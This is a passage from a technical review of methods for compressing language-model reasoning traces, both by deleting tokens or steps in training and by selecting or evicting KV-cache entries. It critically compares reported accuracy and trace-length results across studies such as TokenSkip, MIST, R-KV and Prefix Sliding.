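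Truncation also affects TokenSkip's own MATH-500 results. Xia and colleagues reduced the output limit in proportion to $\gamma$, from 1,024 tokens to 512 at a nominal share of 50%. Some of the drop from 48.6% to 40.2% therefore comes from traces that were cut off. When they restored the full limit, TokenSkip beat the original model by 1.3 to 2.6 points at nominal shares of 70% to 90%. This may be because shorter traces reached the limit less often, since many traces on this benchmark had reached it.

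Larger models lose less accuracy when their traces are shortened. With a target of keeping half the tokens on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 lost 9.3 percentage points with 3 billion parameters, 5.4 with 7 billion and 1.7 with 14 billion. With a target of keeping 60%, the 14B model's average trace fell from 313 tokens to 181, and its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.7%, a difference of about five questions out of 1,319. Xia and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding shortcuts between the important tokens. Larger models may also just need less written working for grade-school arithmetic.

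There seems to be a limit to how much can be deleted, though. When Xia and colleagues added traces cut to 30% and 40% of their original length to the training mixture, the model stopped keeping to the requested length at those settings, and it also followed the milder settings less closely.

### Traces of several thousand tokens

These traces are only a few hundred tokens long and come from ordinary chat models. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) deleted tokens from DeepSeek-R1 traces, which run to thousands of tokens. They trained ordinary Qwen and Llama models on the shortened traces, so these models first learned to reason at length from text with missing tokens.

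Their method, Conditional Token Selection (CTS), asks how much easier a token is to predict for a model that already knows the question and the answer. In terms of probabilities, the score of token $y_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{P(y_i \mid y_{<i})} - \frac{1}{P(y_i \mid \text{question},\ \text{answer},\ y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the trace so far. If knowing the question and answer raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the token scores 10 − 2 = 8. A "the" with a probability of 0.8 in both cases scores 0 and is among the first to go. The model that supplies these probabilities needed training of its own, because an untrained one tended to delete common but necessary symbols. In one problem it removed the 3 from the fraction 1/3.

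Yuan and colleagues compared CTS with TokenSkip's scorer. These are the MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Share of training text kept (CTS / TokenSkip) | CTS accuracy (%) | CTS tokens written | TokenSkip accuracy (%) | TokenSkip tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90.2 | 5,012 | 90.2 | 5,012 |
| 87% / 88% | 91.6 | 4,703 | 86.6 | 4,941 |
| 81% / 80% | 90.8 | 4,922 | 83.4 | 5,549 |
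| 74% / 71% | 86.4 | 3,310 | 78.2 | 6,566 |
| 66% / 62% | 81.0 | 3,787 | 62.8 | 8,595 |
| 58% / 50% | 75.6 | 2,036 | 47.8 | 9,824 |

With CTS, about a fifth of the text can be deleted before accuracy starts to fall steadily. Accuracy falls more sharply on AIME 2024, from 40% to 10% when CTS keeps 58% of the text. The abstract instead highlights GPQA-Diamond, where the same model lost only 5 points while writing 75.8% fewer tokens, but guessing would score 25% on that test.

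TokenSkip's scorer does much worse here than on short traces, and models trained on the text it prunes write more as that text gets shorter. Yuan and colleagues found that on hard problems these models often repeat a phrase until they reach the 32,768-token limit. They suspect that the scorer, LLMLingua-2, which learned from meeting transcripts, removes the words that end a line of reasoning. If so, the training text needs to keep some tokens that add nothing to the argument, because the model learns from them when to stop.

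The small gains at 87% are harder to interpret. The gain on AIME 2024 is three problems. Yuan and colleagues also limited training sequences to 4,096 tokens, while the R1 traces they used to prepare their scorer averaged about 5,800. If that limit cut off the ends of long traces, the shortened traces had an advantage because more of them fit within it. The experiment again had no random baseline.

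### Scored tokens against random tokens

Singh and Hakkani-Tür took traces from stronger models, cut them to the same length by five different rules, and trained a weaker model, Llama-2-7B, on each version. One rule was their own greedy deletion, and another kept tokens at random. On GSM8K, greedy deletion gave the best results at every fraction of text kept, and TokenSkip's scorer came second. With random deletion, accuracy fell sharply when little text remained. All the trained models still beat Llama-2-7B without this training, so a model can learn something useful even from random fragments.

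Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, ran a similar comparison with TokenSkip's training recipe. Their own scorer, MIST, combines two measurements of a token's internal state $h_i$. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the trace and $a$ the correct answer. Then

$$\phi_i = \log p(a \mid x, c) - \log p(a \mid x, c^{h_i \to 0})$$

is the loss in the answer's log-probability when the state is set to zero, and

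$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid x, \text{patch}(i)) - \log p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$$

is the gain when the model has no trace at all and receives only that one state, by activation patching. The two measures rank tokens very differently, with a mean rank correlation of −0.07. Computing them exactly would take a separate run for every token, so MIST approximates both from gradients.

The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in percent, averaged over training shares from 50% to 90%. "Surprisal" keeps the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, and H2O here keeps those that get the most attention from the answer.

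| Scorer | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIST | −2.4 | −1.3 | +5.3 | +1.2 |
| TokenSkip's scorer | −4.3 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| Surprisal | −29.2 | −39.5 | −14.1 | −14.1 |
| H2O | −45.2 | −32.6 | −6.7 | −6.6 |

MIST also outperformed uniform deletion, which keeps a random subset of the same size. In a separate test on 100 finished MATH traces, the tokens with the highest exact $\phi_i$ supported the answer better than random ones, whatever share was kept. So the choice of which individual tokens to delete matters. But a scorer with access to the correct answer has an advantage in the MATH test, because it can favor the places where that answer appears in the trace. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the final "$120" is among the highest-scoring tokens.

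### Deleting the most predictable steps

Whole steps are a different matter. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, rank steps by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was when it wrote them. At each position the model assigns a probability $p(w)$ to every token $w$ in its vocabulary, and the entropy of that position is

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w) \log_2 p(w).$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 bits when one token is certain, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split. In the running example, the entropy after "42 + 84 =" is close to zero because only 126 makes sense. It is higher at the start of a sentence, where the model might continue, check its work or try something else. Li and colleagues define a step's entropy as the sum of its tokens' entropies, and also propose using the average to correct for length.

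A short proof supports the idea. Let $S$ be a step and $A$ the answer. The information that $S$ provides about $A$, given all the other steps, can't exceed the entropy of $S$ given those other steps. That entropy can't exceed the entropy of $S$ given only the earlier steps, which is the step entropy. So a step that was easy to predict adds little information about the answer.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't account for computation. By this measure, "126" adds nothing after "42 + 84 =", since the sum already determines it. The same is true of every step in an arithmetic problem, because the question determines the answer. The model writes the steps anyway because working out the answer all at once is hard.

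In the main experiment, Li and colleagues took 50 mathematics problems and traces from a 7B distilled R1 model. They split each trace into steps at blank lines, replaced some of the steps with a skip marker, and had the model answer. Accuracy stayed at 74%, the same as with the full trace, when they replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy, which contain about 40% of the tokens. Accuracy began to fall at 40% of steps when they replaced steps at random, and immediately when they started with the highest-entropy steps.

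The comparison counts steps instead of tokens, which makes it look more decisive than it is. If the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy hold 40% of the tokens, the other 20% hold 60% and are, on average, six times as long. Deleting 40% of steps at random also removes about 40% of the tokens, so accuracy falls at about the same share of deleted tokens under low-entropy and random deletion. Deleting the fifth of steps with the highest entropy removes more than half of the text, which may be enough to explain why it lowers accuracy so much.

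The 80% figure also leaves out some losses. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems, and a 14B model lost about 7 points on both AIME sets. Qwen3-8B gained 2 points on one and lost 1 on the other. The large samples are more reliable. On 40,000 problems accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2%, and on 90,000 it fell from 48.4% to 47.3%. These losses are small, but with so many problems they are unlikely to be due to chance.

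After any text deletion, a model may recompute the missing steps. When Li and colleagues tested the 32B model QwQ with no trace, it still scored 93.9% on GSM8K, compared with 94.1% with the full trace, so deletion experiments on GSM8K reveal little about this model. On AIME 2024, it scored 79.1% with the full trace, 74.1% with the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy removed, and 62.1% with no trace. That last score is hard to explain unless the model works through the problem in its answer.

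### Random sentences

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fixes both problems. It measures the share of each trace kept by counting tokens, and limits the model's answer to 64 tokens. The experiment tests six models from three families on three years of AIME problems, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic's logic puzzles. The models wrote up to eight traces for each problem, and the analysis excluded any still unfinished after 16,384 tokens.

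The procedure ranks the sentences of a trace by average entropy and adds them one at a time until they fill a token budget, which ranges from 1% to 90% of the trace. It then puts the chosen sentences back in their original order, closes the trace, and adds "Therefore, the answer is" for the model to complete. One version keeps the sentences with the highest entropy, as Li and colleagues do, another keeps those with the lowest, and the random baseline picks whole sentences at random. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number the model gets right with the full trace.

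With half or more of the trace deleted, gpt-oss-20b kept 78–90% of its full-trace accuracy on AIME 2025 when the remaining sentences were selected at random, 60–89% when they were high-entropy sentences, and 40–79% when they were low-entropy ones. The next table averages this measure over all budgets. A value of 0.93 means the shortened traces led to 93% as many correct answers as the full ones. The other columns give the difference from random selection.

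| Model | AIME 2025: random | High entropy kept | Low entropy kept | ZebraLogic: random | High entropy kept | Low entropy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.080 | −0.001 | 0.950 | −0.007 | −0.045 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | −0.064 | +0.011 | 0.951 | −0.001 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.777 | −0.082 | −0.001 | 0.936 | −0.018 | −0.016 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.914 | −0.056 | −0.124 | 0.973 | −0.013 | −0.022 |
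| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.060 | −0.129 | 0.876 | −0.052 | −0.026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.082 | −0.023 | 0.888 | −0.027 | +0.016 |

Keeping the high-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones for every model in every AIME year. Across all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, it beat random selection by 0.01 or more only three times, and never by more than 0.03. The abstract's claim that entropy has no advantage in any setting is therefore slightly too strong.

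This experiment removes the main reason to think that predictable steps are the ones to delete, though it isn't an exact replication of Li and colleagues' experiment. They treated paragraphs as steps and left a marker in place of each deleted step, and none of the six models here is a distilled R1 model.

Given random sentences making up 1% to 30% of the trace, the two Qwen models still kept 77–78% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025, and Gemma-4-E4B, the weakest case, kept 43%. A random tenth or fifth of a mathematical argument seems unlikely to be enough to reconstruct the rest, especially in 64 tokens.

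A more likely explanation is that the traces state their answers many times. If the answer appears in ten sentences and we keep each sentence with a probability of 20%, at least one of the ten survives in 89% of cases, and the model only has to copy it. Nikankin and colleagues removed such sentences in their deletion experiments, but *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* doesn't. Copying would also help explain why keeping high-entropy sentences does badly, because a repeated answer is easy to predict and this rule would tend to drop it. It can't be the full explanation, though, because keeping the most predictable sentences did far worse than chance for two of the models.

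Deleting random tokens does much more damage than deleting random sentences. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the average over all budgets is 0.93 when random sentences are kept and 0.49 when random tokens are kept. For budgets up to 30%, the averages are 0.77 and 0.05. Across the six models, preserving 90% of the accuracy required keeping an average of 73% of the trace when tokens were chosen at random. Keeping whole sentences can preserve the results they state, which are often lost when only scattered tokens remain.

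Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, find the same difference between steps and tokens when they train models on shortened traces. They scored both steps and tokens with entropy, surprisal and LLMLingua-2. Accuracy was similar with all three scorers when they deleted whole steps. When they deleted many single tokens, accuracy collapsed with entropy and surprisal, especially in mathematics, but declined smoothly with LLMLingua-2.

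Lyu and colleagues explain the result for steps by arguing that the scorers agree on a common backbone of important steps. As evidence they give the overlap between the steps that two scorers keep, which is the number kept by both divided by the number kept by at least one. For entropy and LLMLingua-2 it is 0.75, 0.53 and 0.36 at deletion rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. But two scorers that each keep a random share $p$ of the steps would have an expected overlap of about

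$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p},$$

or 0.82, 0.54 and 0.33 at the same rates. So entropy and LLMLingua-2 agree about as often as two random choices would. They seem to keep largely unrelated sets of steps and get similar accuracy anyway, which fits the success of random sentences better than it fits a common backbone. Lyu and colleagues also note that long traces repeat and rephrase their main steps throughout, and that models trained on them tolerate more deletion than models trained on short traces.

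### Writing less and needing less

Either claim can be true without the other. If a model tries two approaches that fail and then solves the problem with a third, we can delete both failed attempts afterwards and the answer still follows, but the model may have needed them to find the third approach.

Guo and colleagues found that models kept almost all their accuracy with only the 30% of trace tokens that get the most attention from the answer. Zhao and colleagues also chose tokens by answer attention, but they trained models on the shortened traces. Those models lost 33–45% of their accuracy on GSM8K, even though the traces kept 70% of their text on average. The two studies used different models and traces, so the comparison is loose. But an answer tends to attend to places where the result is already written down, and a model that learns to write only those places has no way to reach the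 result.

A model can learn to omit words that it needs when it reads a trace written in the usual style. Li and colleagues deleted the lowest-entropy tokens from finished traces, and a 14B distilled R1 model became clearly less accurate once 20% were gone. Xia and colleagues trained a 14B model to omit words, and it wrote 42% fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Their study used easier problems and a different method of scoring tokens, but training probably matters too, since it makes the shortened style familiar to the model.

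Shorter training text doesn't guarantee shorter output. Lyu and colleagues found that models trained on shortened versions of short traces write concisely, but those trained on shortened versions of long traces still write at length. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, cutting the training text by an average of 30% shortened the output of MIST-trained models by only 9–21%.

Li and colleagues got larger reductions by adding reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and skipped steps, and penalized long outputs and too many skip markers. Their 7B model then wrote 57% fewer tokens on AIME 2024, but its accuracy fell by about 6 points. Without the two penalties, the model learned to produce large numbers of skip markers. Its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 88% to 51%, and its outputs became longer than before.

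## How much of the stored trace can be ignored or discarded during reasoning?

Experiments on the KV cache can show how much of a trace a model reads while it is still writing, which deleting text from a finished trace can't. Sparse selection shows how many earlier tokens the model needs for a single step, while eviction shows how many it needs for all the later steps combined.

A model may need to keep much more of the trace in its cache than it reads at any one step. Suppose it works out the prices of ten items, one per line, and then adds them up one at a time. For each addition, it reads only the running total and the next price, so a selection budget of two numbers is enough throughout. With eviction, all ten prices have to be in the cache when the adding starts, because the model will use each of them once.

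In general, let $S_u$ be the set of tokens that step $u$ reads. Selection needs room for the largest single $S_u$. Eviction after step $t$ needs room for

$$\Big|\{1,\dots,t\}\cap\bigcup_{u>t} S_u\Big|$$

tokens, which is everything already written that some later step reads. The gap depends on how much the sets change. If every step reads the same 2,000 tokens out of 10,000, the two numbers are equal. If every step read a fresh random 2,000, twenty steps would cover almost 99% of the trace between them.

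### What a single step reads

*SeerAttention-R* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the stored trace can be ignored in four reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It adds a small network, called a gate, to the attention layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The gate learns to predict which 64-token blocks of the cache would get the most attention, and the model reads only the top-scoring blocks.

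An "oracle" version computes full attention first and then lets the model read only the blocks that received the most attention. This saves no time, but it shows how well selection could work with perfect predictions. For Qwen3-14B, oracle selection of about 2,000 tokens per step matched full attention on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. With 1,000 tokens, AIME accuracy dropped somewhat, mainly when the blocks were 128 tokens long.

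The learned gate needs a larger token budget. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, with an older rule, Quest, for comparison. Quest needs no training and estimates the highest attention score each block could contain.

| Tokens read per step | Gate: accuracy (%) | Gate: trace length | Quest: accuracy (%) | Quest: trace length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 19,800 | 13.3 | 30,000 |
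| 4,000 | 72.3 | 16,300 | 44.2 | 22,900 |
| 6,000 | 74.2 | 15,300 | 52.5 | 19,600 |
| 8,000 | 75.1 | 15,100 | 59.6 | 17,200 |
| All | 74.5 | 15,100 | 74.5 | 15,100 |

When the gate selects 4,000 tokens per step, about a quarter of the average completed trace, accuracy falls by 2 points and traces become 8% longer. At 2,000 tokens, accuracy falls by 18 points. The oracle lost no accuracy at 2,000, although it was tested on a larger model, so most of the gate's loss probably comes from picking the wrong blocks rather than reading too few. Quest looks worse here than in normal use because Gao and colleagues gave it blocks of 64 tokens instead of its usual 16 and applied it to the first two layers, where it normally isn't used.

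The figure of 2,000 tokens per step is for one key-value head, though, and each head selects its own blocks. A layer of Qwen3-14B has eight of these heads, so if they picked entirely different blocks, the layer would read 16,000 different tokens in a single step, as many as a typical AIME trace contains.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention avoids this ambiguity, because all heads in a layer share one selection. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the "lightning indexer", that gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

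$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s).$$

The sum runs over the indexer's own few heads. The weights $w_{t,j}$ and queries $q_{t,j}$ come from the current token, the key $k_s$ comes from the earlier token, and the ReLU sets negative matches to zero. The layer then attends to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which are 1.6% of the history at the 128K-token context length that DeepSeek used in training.

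DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the model's ordinary attention, summed over all heads. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with selection switched on. The result shows that a model can learn to work from 2,048 tokens per layer, while the gate experiments show how much of the trace can be ignored without changing the model.

DeepSeek compared the sparse model with a full-attention predecessor with matching training. The sparse model scored 89.3% on AIME 2025, against the predecessor's 88.4%, and 79.9% on GPQA-Diamond, against 80.7%. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest, it scored 83.6%, against 86.1%, according to the copy of the results in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp AWQ*. The differences are small, and neither model scored higher on all three tests.

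### How eviction rules choose

In periodic eviction, the cache grows to its budget plus a buffer and is then cut back to the budget. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a buffer of 128 tokens. Each cut keeps the eight newest tokens and fills the rest of the budget with the highest-scoring of the others. A discarded token can't be reread for the rest of the trace, so the scores have to predict from past attention which tokens the model will use later.

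H2O's score is the total attention a token has received so far:

$$\mathrm{H2O}_i = \sum_{u=i+1}^{t} \alpha_{u,i},$$

where $\alpha_{u,i}$ is the attention weight on token $i$ at step $u$. The sum favors old tokens. One that got a weight of 0.001 at each of 900 steps has a total of 0.9 and beats a new result that got 0.05 at each of 10 steps, for a total of 0.5.

SnapKV, originally a method for compressing long prompts, avoids this by counting only the attention from the last $w$ tokens:

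$$I_i = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=1}^{w}\ \max_{i-W\,\le\, m\,<\,i+W} \alpha_{j,m}.$$

The maximum gives each token the highest weight within about $W$ places of it, so the words around an important number tend to be kept with the number.

R-KV keeps this importance score and subtracts a penalty for redundancy. For each token it computes the cosine similarity between that token's key vector and all the others in the cache, takes the average $\bar S_i$, and turns the averages into scores that sum to 1:

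$$R_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(\bar S_i), \qquad Z_i = \lambda I_i - (1-\lambda) R_i.$$

The tokens with the highest $Z_i$ stay. A further adjustment is meant to spare the most recent of several near-copies.

Cai and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight on the attention-based importance score, to 0.1. Attention still often decides which tokens are kept, because a few tokens have very high importance scores while the redundancy scores are all fairly similar. Using either score alone gave the lowest accuracy on MATH-500. Without the attention term, the cache can lose the first four tokens, which serve as attention sinks.

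### Near-full accuracy with a tenth of the cache

Cai and colleagues tested R-KV on two distilled R1 models, with 64 answers to every problem. They report four "lossless" budgets:

| Model and test | Budget | Share of average trace | Full cache (%) | R-KV (%) | SnapKV (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 1,536 | 10% | 49.8 | 51.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 3,072 | 25% | 65.7 | 64.3 | 52.9 |
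| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 1,024 | 34% | 82.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 1,536 | 54% | 94.6 | 92.7 | 90.9 |

The abstract's claim of nearly full performance with 10% of the cache comes from the first row, and the other cases needed 25% to 54%. "Lossless" also overstates the result in the last row, because a drop of 1.9 points is too large to be chance with 64 answers to each of 500 problems.

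The 10% also applies only at the end of an average trace, and the share is larger before that. Averaged over a whole trace of length $L$, the share available under a budget of $B$ entries is

$$\frac{B}{L}\left(1+\ln\frac{L}{B}\right),$$

which comes to 33% for 1,536 entries and the Llama model's average of 15,536 tokens. On the other hand, a trace that runs to the limit of 32,768 tokens ends with less than 5%.

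Results for the distilled Qwen-14B allow a rough comparison between how many tokens a single step reads and how many the cache must keep. On AIME 2024, Gao and colleagues found that their gate typically needs about 4,000 tokens per step to match full attention across the models they tested, including this one. R-KV came within 1.4 points of the model's full accuracy with 3,072 permanently stored entries, and exceeded it with 4,096. So the cache that serves all later steps doesn't seem to need many more entries than a single step reads. But the gate has to select whole blocks of 64 tokens, including unneeded neighbors of useful ones, while R-KV selects tokens individually. The model can also work out a lost result again, so it may manage without tokens that it would otherwise have reread.

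Cai and colleagues attribute R-KV's success to repetition in reasoning traces. Their models' outputs were 8 to 14 times as long as the reference solutions, and the average word or word pair occurred 5 to 7 times as often. The second figure is weaker evidence of repetition than it seems, because longer texts reuse words more anyway.

One hand-picked example from the R-KV paper shows how a rule based on attention alone can fill a cache with copies of the same sentence. In a problem about a class of 30 students, the model finds that 10% of 30 is 3, so 3 students leave early. It then repeats this reasoning 13 times, over 581 words, and reaches the same conclusion each time. SnapKV, which uses attention alone, kept many of these copies because each repetition attends to the earlier ones it resembles. R-KV's choices were spread more evenly over the trace.

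### A wider comparison of eviction rules

Liu and colleagues tested much smaller caches, with budgets of 128 to 512 entries, on 100 random questions from each of eight benchmarks covering mathematics, reading comprehension, logic and common sense. They used an ordinary Llama model and four reasoning models, each limited to writing 2,048 tokens. The eviction rules included H2O, R-KV and SnapKV-D, a version of SnapKV that chooses which tokens to keep again every 128 tokens. StreamingLLM keeps only the first four tokens and the most recent ones. KNorm evicts the tokens with the longest key vectors, because tokens with short ones tend to attract attention.

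They also tracked what they call critical tokens, such as names, quantities and other key entities, and counted how many were still in the cache at the last step of GSM8K problems. These are the results for the distilled Llama-8B model:

| Rule | GSM8K accuracy, 128 entries (%) | GSM8K accuracy, 512 entries (%) | MATH-500 accuracy, 512 entries (%) | Critical tokens kept, 128 entries (%) | Critical tokens kept, 512 entries (%) |
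| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 70 | 70 | 46 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| SnapKV-D | 72 | 72 | 41 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| H2O | 37 | 61 | 36 | 71.6 | 72.3 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 | 56 | 29 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| R-KV | 5 | 17 | 2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| KNorm | 0 | 28 | 6 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

Liu and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that SnapKV-D and H2O do well on reasoning models because they keep names and quantities. At 128 entries, SnapKV-D, R-KV and KNorm kept exactly the same share of critical tokens, yet their accuracy was 72%, 5% and 0%. Across all the reasoning models measured, every rule kept between 65% and 74% of them.

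The measure may be the problem. The full cache discards nothing and should score 100%, but it scores 76–82% on the reasoning models, so the measure must miss some tokens that are in the cache. The score also hardly changes when the budget quadruples, possibly because a name counts as kept if any copy of it survives in any head.

SnapKV-D's accuracy on GSM8K is also odd, because it matches the full cache with only 128 entries and doesn't improve with 512, while every other rule does. The GSM8K prompts in the LazyEviction experiments averaged 86 tokens, so a 128-entry cache would hold little besides the question.

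R-KV's scores are even harder to reconcile with those its inventors reported. For the distilled Llama-8B on MATH-500 with 512 entries, Cai and colleagues report 77% for R-KV and 64% for SnapKV, while Liu and colleagues report 2% and 41%. The second study capped output at 2,048 tokens, which explains part of the gap. Its full-cache traces averaged 1,727 tokens, so many must have stopped before reaching an answer, and the full cache scored only 46%, compared with 82% in the first study. But the cap applied to all the rules, so it can't explain why R-KV fell below SnapKV. R-KV also scored far below StreamingLLM, which ignores the content of the trace, so the reimplementation may have a fault.

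Small caches also tended to make traces longer. On MATH-500, the distilled Llama-8B averaged 1,764 tokens with H2O and 2,001 with KNorm. The KNorm traces would have run longer without the length cap, but we can't tell by how much. StreamingLLM was an exception, with a slightly shorter average of 1,655.

Liu and colleagues also compared eviction with selection at equal budgets on the distilled Qwen-14B, using the gate from *SeerAttention-R* for selection. With a budget of 384 tokens, selection scored 82% on GSM8K and the eviction method, SnapKV-D, scored 81%. On MATH-500, selection scored 60% and SnapKV-D scored 42%. Selection should have an advantage because it can choose from the whole history, but in this test it also beat the full cache, which scored 47%. The sample of 100 questions is too small to settle the comparison.

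### Keeping the prompt and the latest tokens

Prefix Sliding, the method of Muennighoff and colleagues, computes no scores. It keeps the prompt and a recency window and discards everything in between. Averaged over 64 runs, Qwen3-1.7B gave these results without any extra training:

| Window | AIME 2025: accuracy (%) | AIME 2025: trace length | GPQA: accuracy (%) | GPQA: trace length | MATH-500: accuracy (%) | MATH-500: trace length |
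| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 27.7 | 47,643 | 35.9 | 30,107 | 89.8 | 9,310 |
| 4,096 | 33.9 | 29,943 | 37.0 | 16,707 | 91.5 | 7,069 |
| 8,192 | 35.8 | 19,373 | 38.0 | 13,605 | 91.4 | 6,229 |
| Full attention | 34.2 | 19,158 | 37.6 | 11,403 | 91.7 | 6,056 |

With a window of 4,096 tokens, accuracy stays within 0.6 points of full attention on AIME 2025, GPQA and MATH-500. But the model generates 56% more tokens on AIME 2025, 47% more on GPQA and 17% more on MATH-500. It still finishes sooner, because each token takes less time to generate. Once a trace reaches 32,000 tokens, generation is 3.7 times as fast as with full attention.

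The discarded tokens had some use. The model seems to make up for their loss by writing more, perhaps rederiving what it can no longer read. On AIME 2025, it needed a window of at least 8,192 tokens to match full attention in both accuracy and output length.

Information from beyond the window could also survive in the cached states of tokens still inside it, as it did in the passcode experiment by Kontonis and colleagues. A check that Muennighoff and colleagues made for their training runs gives some idea of how much. They took traces written with a window of 2,048 tokens and recomputed the probabilities of the last 2,048 tokens from only the end of the trace. When they supplied just those tokens, the probabilities were far from the originals, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 0.1. Supplying the last 4,096 tokens, which gives each of the 2,048 its full window, sharply reduced the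 mismatch. Anything earlier can only affect the probabilities indirectly, through other tokens' states. Going back to 8,192 tokens helped slightly, and going back to 16,384 made little further difference. In this setting, not much seems to carry over from beyond the window on average, though the average could hide a few tokens that depend heavily on something older.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared Prefix Sliding with three alternatives on AIME 2025, allowing up to 262,144 tokens per trace and a local window of 4,096 for each:

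- A plain sliding window, which also drops the prompt, soon stopped improving with more thinking time. After 4,096 tokens the model starts to lose the question it is trying to answer.
- "Last k" lets the context fill up, then deletes everything except the prompt and the last 256 tokens and starts again from there.
- The summary method does the same, but carries over a summary of up to 256 tokens that the model writes itself.

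The last two reached good accuracy but took longer than Prefix Sliding. Their set-up explains part of this disadvantage. After each restart, the model has only about 256 tokens of its reasoning and must write thousands more before the context is full again. On average, it sees roughly half as much of its recent work as it would with a sliding window. The software also processes the carried-over text a second time, so that text keeps no information from the tokens that originally surrounded it. In one example, the summary already contained the lengths of both parallel sides of a trapezoid, but the model started the problem over.

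In their main training experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model with full attention and at most 8,192 tokens per trace, and another with an attention window of 8,192 tokens and much longer traces. The second earned higher rewards, so with the same memory, letting the model keep writing was more useful than letting it reread all of a short trace. This doesn't show that the old tokens had no value, because the full-attention model had to stop early. A shorter run with a 7B model is a fairer test, since both versions trained on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. In that run, a window of 8,192 tokens performed about as well as full attention.

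In *Not All Thoughts Matter*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues propose RollingWindowReasoner, a similar rule that keeps the first and last windows of the cache. They report that two model families had similar accuracy with half the cache on mathematics, programming and academic questions. That is a much smaller reduction than the one from the 4,096-token window on AIME 2025.

### Why the percentages don't compare

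Trace length has the largest effect on these percentages. The distilled Llama-8B writes about five times as much on AIME 2024 as on MATH-500, but R-KV needed only 1,536 entries on AIME, compared with 1,024 on MATH-500. The share of the trace it had to keep therefore fell from 34% to 10%. For a given model, the number of entries needed varies less than the percentage.

How much of the trace can be discarded also depends on the task. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Prefix Sliding needed a window of at least 16,384 tokens to match full attention. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the model often starts a function, then reasons in code comments for thousands of tokens. By the time it returns to the code, the beginning of the function may have left the window.

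How much can be discarded also varies by model, and the effect of size is inconsistent. Gao and colleagues found that sparse selection works better with larger models, but in the R-KV experiments the 14B model needed twice as many cache entries as the 8B model on AIME 2024. Those two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

Budgets also differ in how they treat the prompt. Prefix Sliding always keeps it and doesn't count it towards the window. R-KV selects from prompt and trace tokens together to fill its budget, and StreamingLLM guarantees places for only the first four prompt tokens. This hardly matters for a short question when the budget is 4,096 entries, but at 128 the question can take up most of the budget.

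Finally, eviction changes the length of the trace, and therefore the percentage of it that the model keeps. With a 2,048-token window, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 47,643 tokens per AIME 2025 problem, two and a half times as many as with full attention. The window is 4% of the longer traces but 11% of the full-attention traces, and the first figure is lower only because losing the old tokens made the model write more.

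## Does it matter which cached tokens are kept?

Most eviction rules rank tokens by a score, and a paper proposing a new score usually shows that it beats older ones. These comparisons can't show how much ranking helps, since the new score may win only because the older ones do worse than chance. A proper control keeps the same number of tokens but picks them at random.

### Random eviction with a protected prompt

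In *Random Attention*, Wang and colleagues built a control that chooses at random which cached entries to keep. It never evicts the newest 64 entries or the prompt, which includes system instructions and formatting markers as well as the question. Every 64 tokens, each key-value head assigns new random numbers to the remaining entries and keeps those with the highest numbers until its budget is full. Each head draws its own numbers, so one head may keep a token that another drops.

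They tested the rule on Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and on Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning. The six tasks were MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025, AIME 2026, HMMT and LiveCodeBench. The budgets ranged from 1,024 entries on MATH-500 to 4,096 on the contest problems, about a quarter of a typical full-cache trace, or a third on LiveCodeBench. They compared it with SnapKV, R-KV and two newer rules, VaSE and TriAttention. VaSE favors tokens with unusually large value vectors, and TriAttention predicts how much attention a token will get at each distance.

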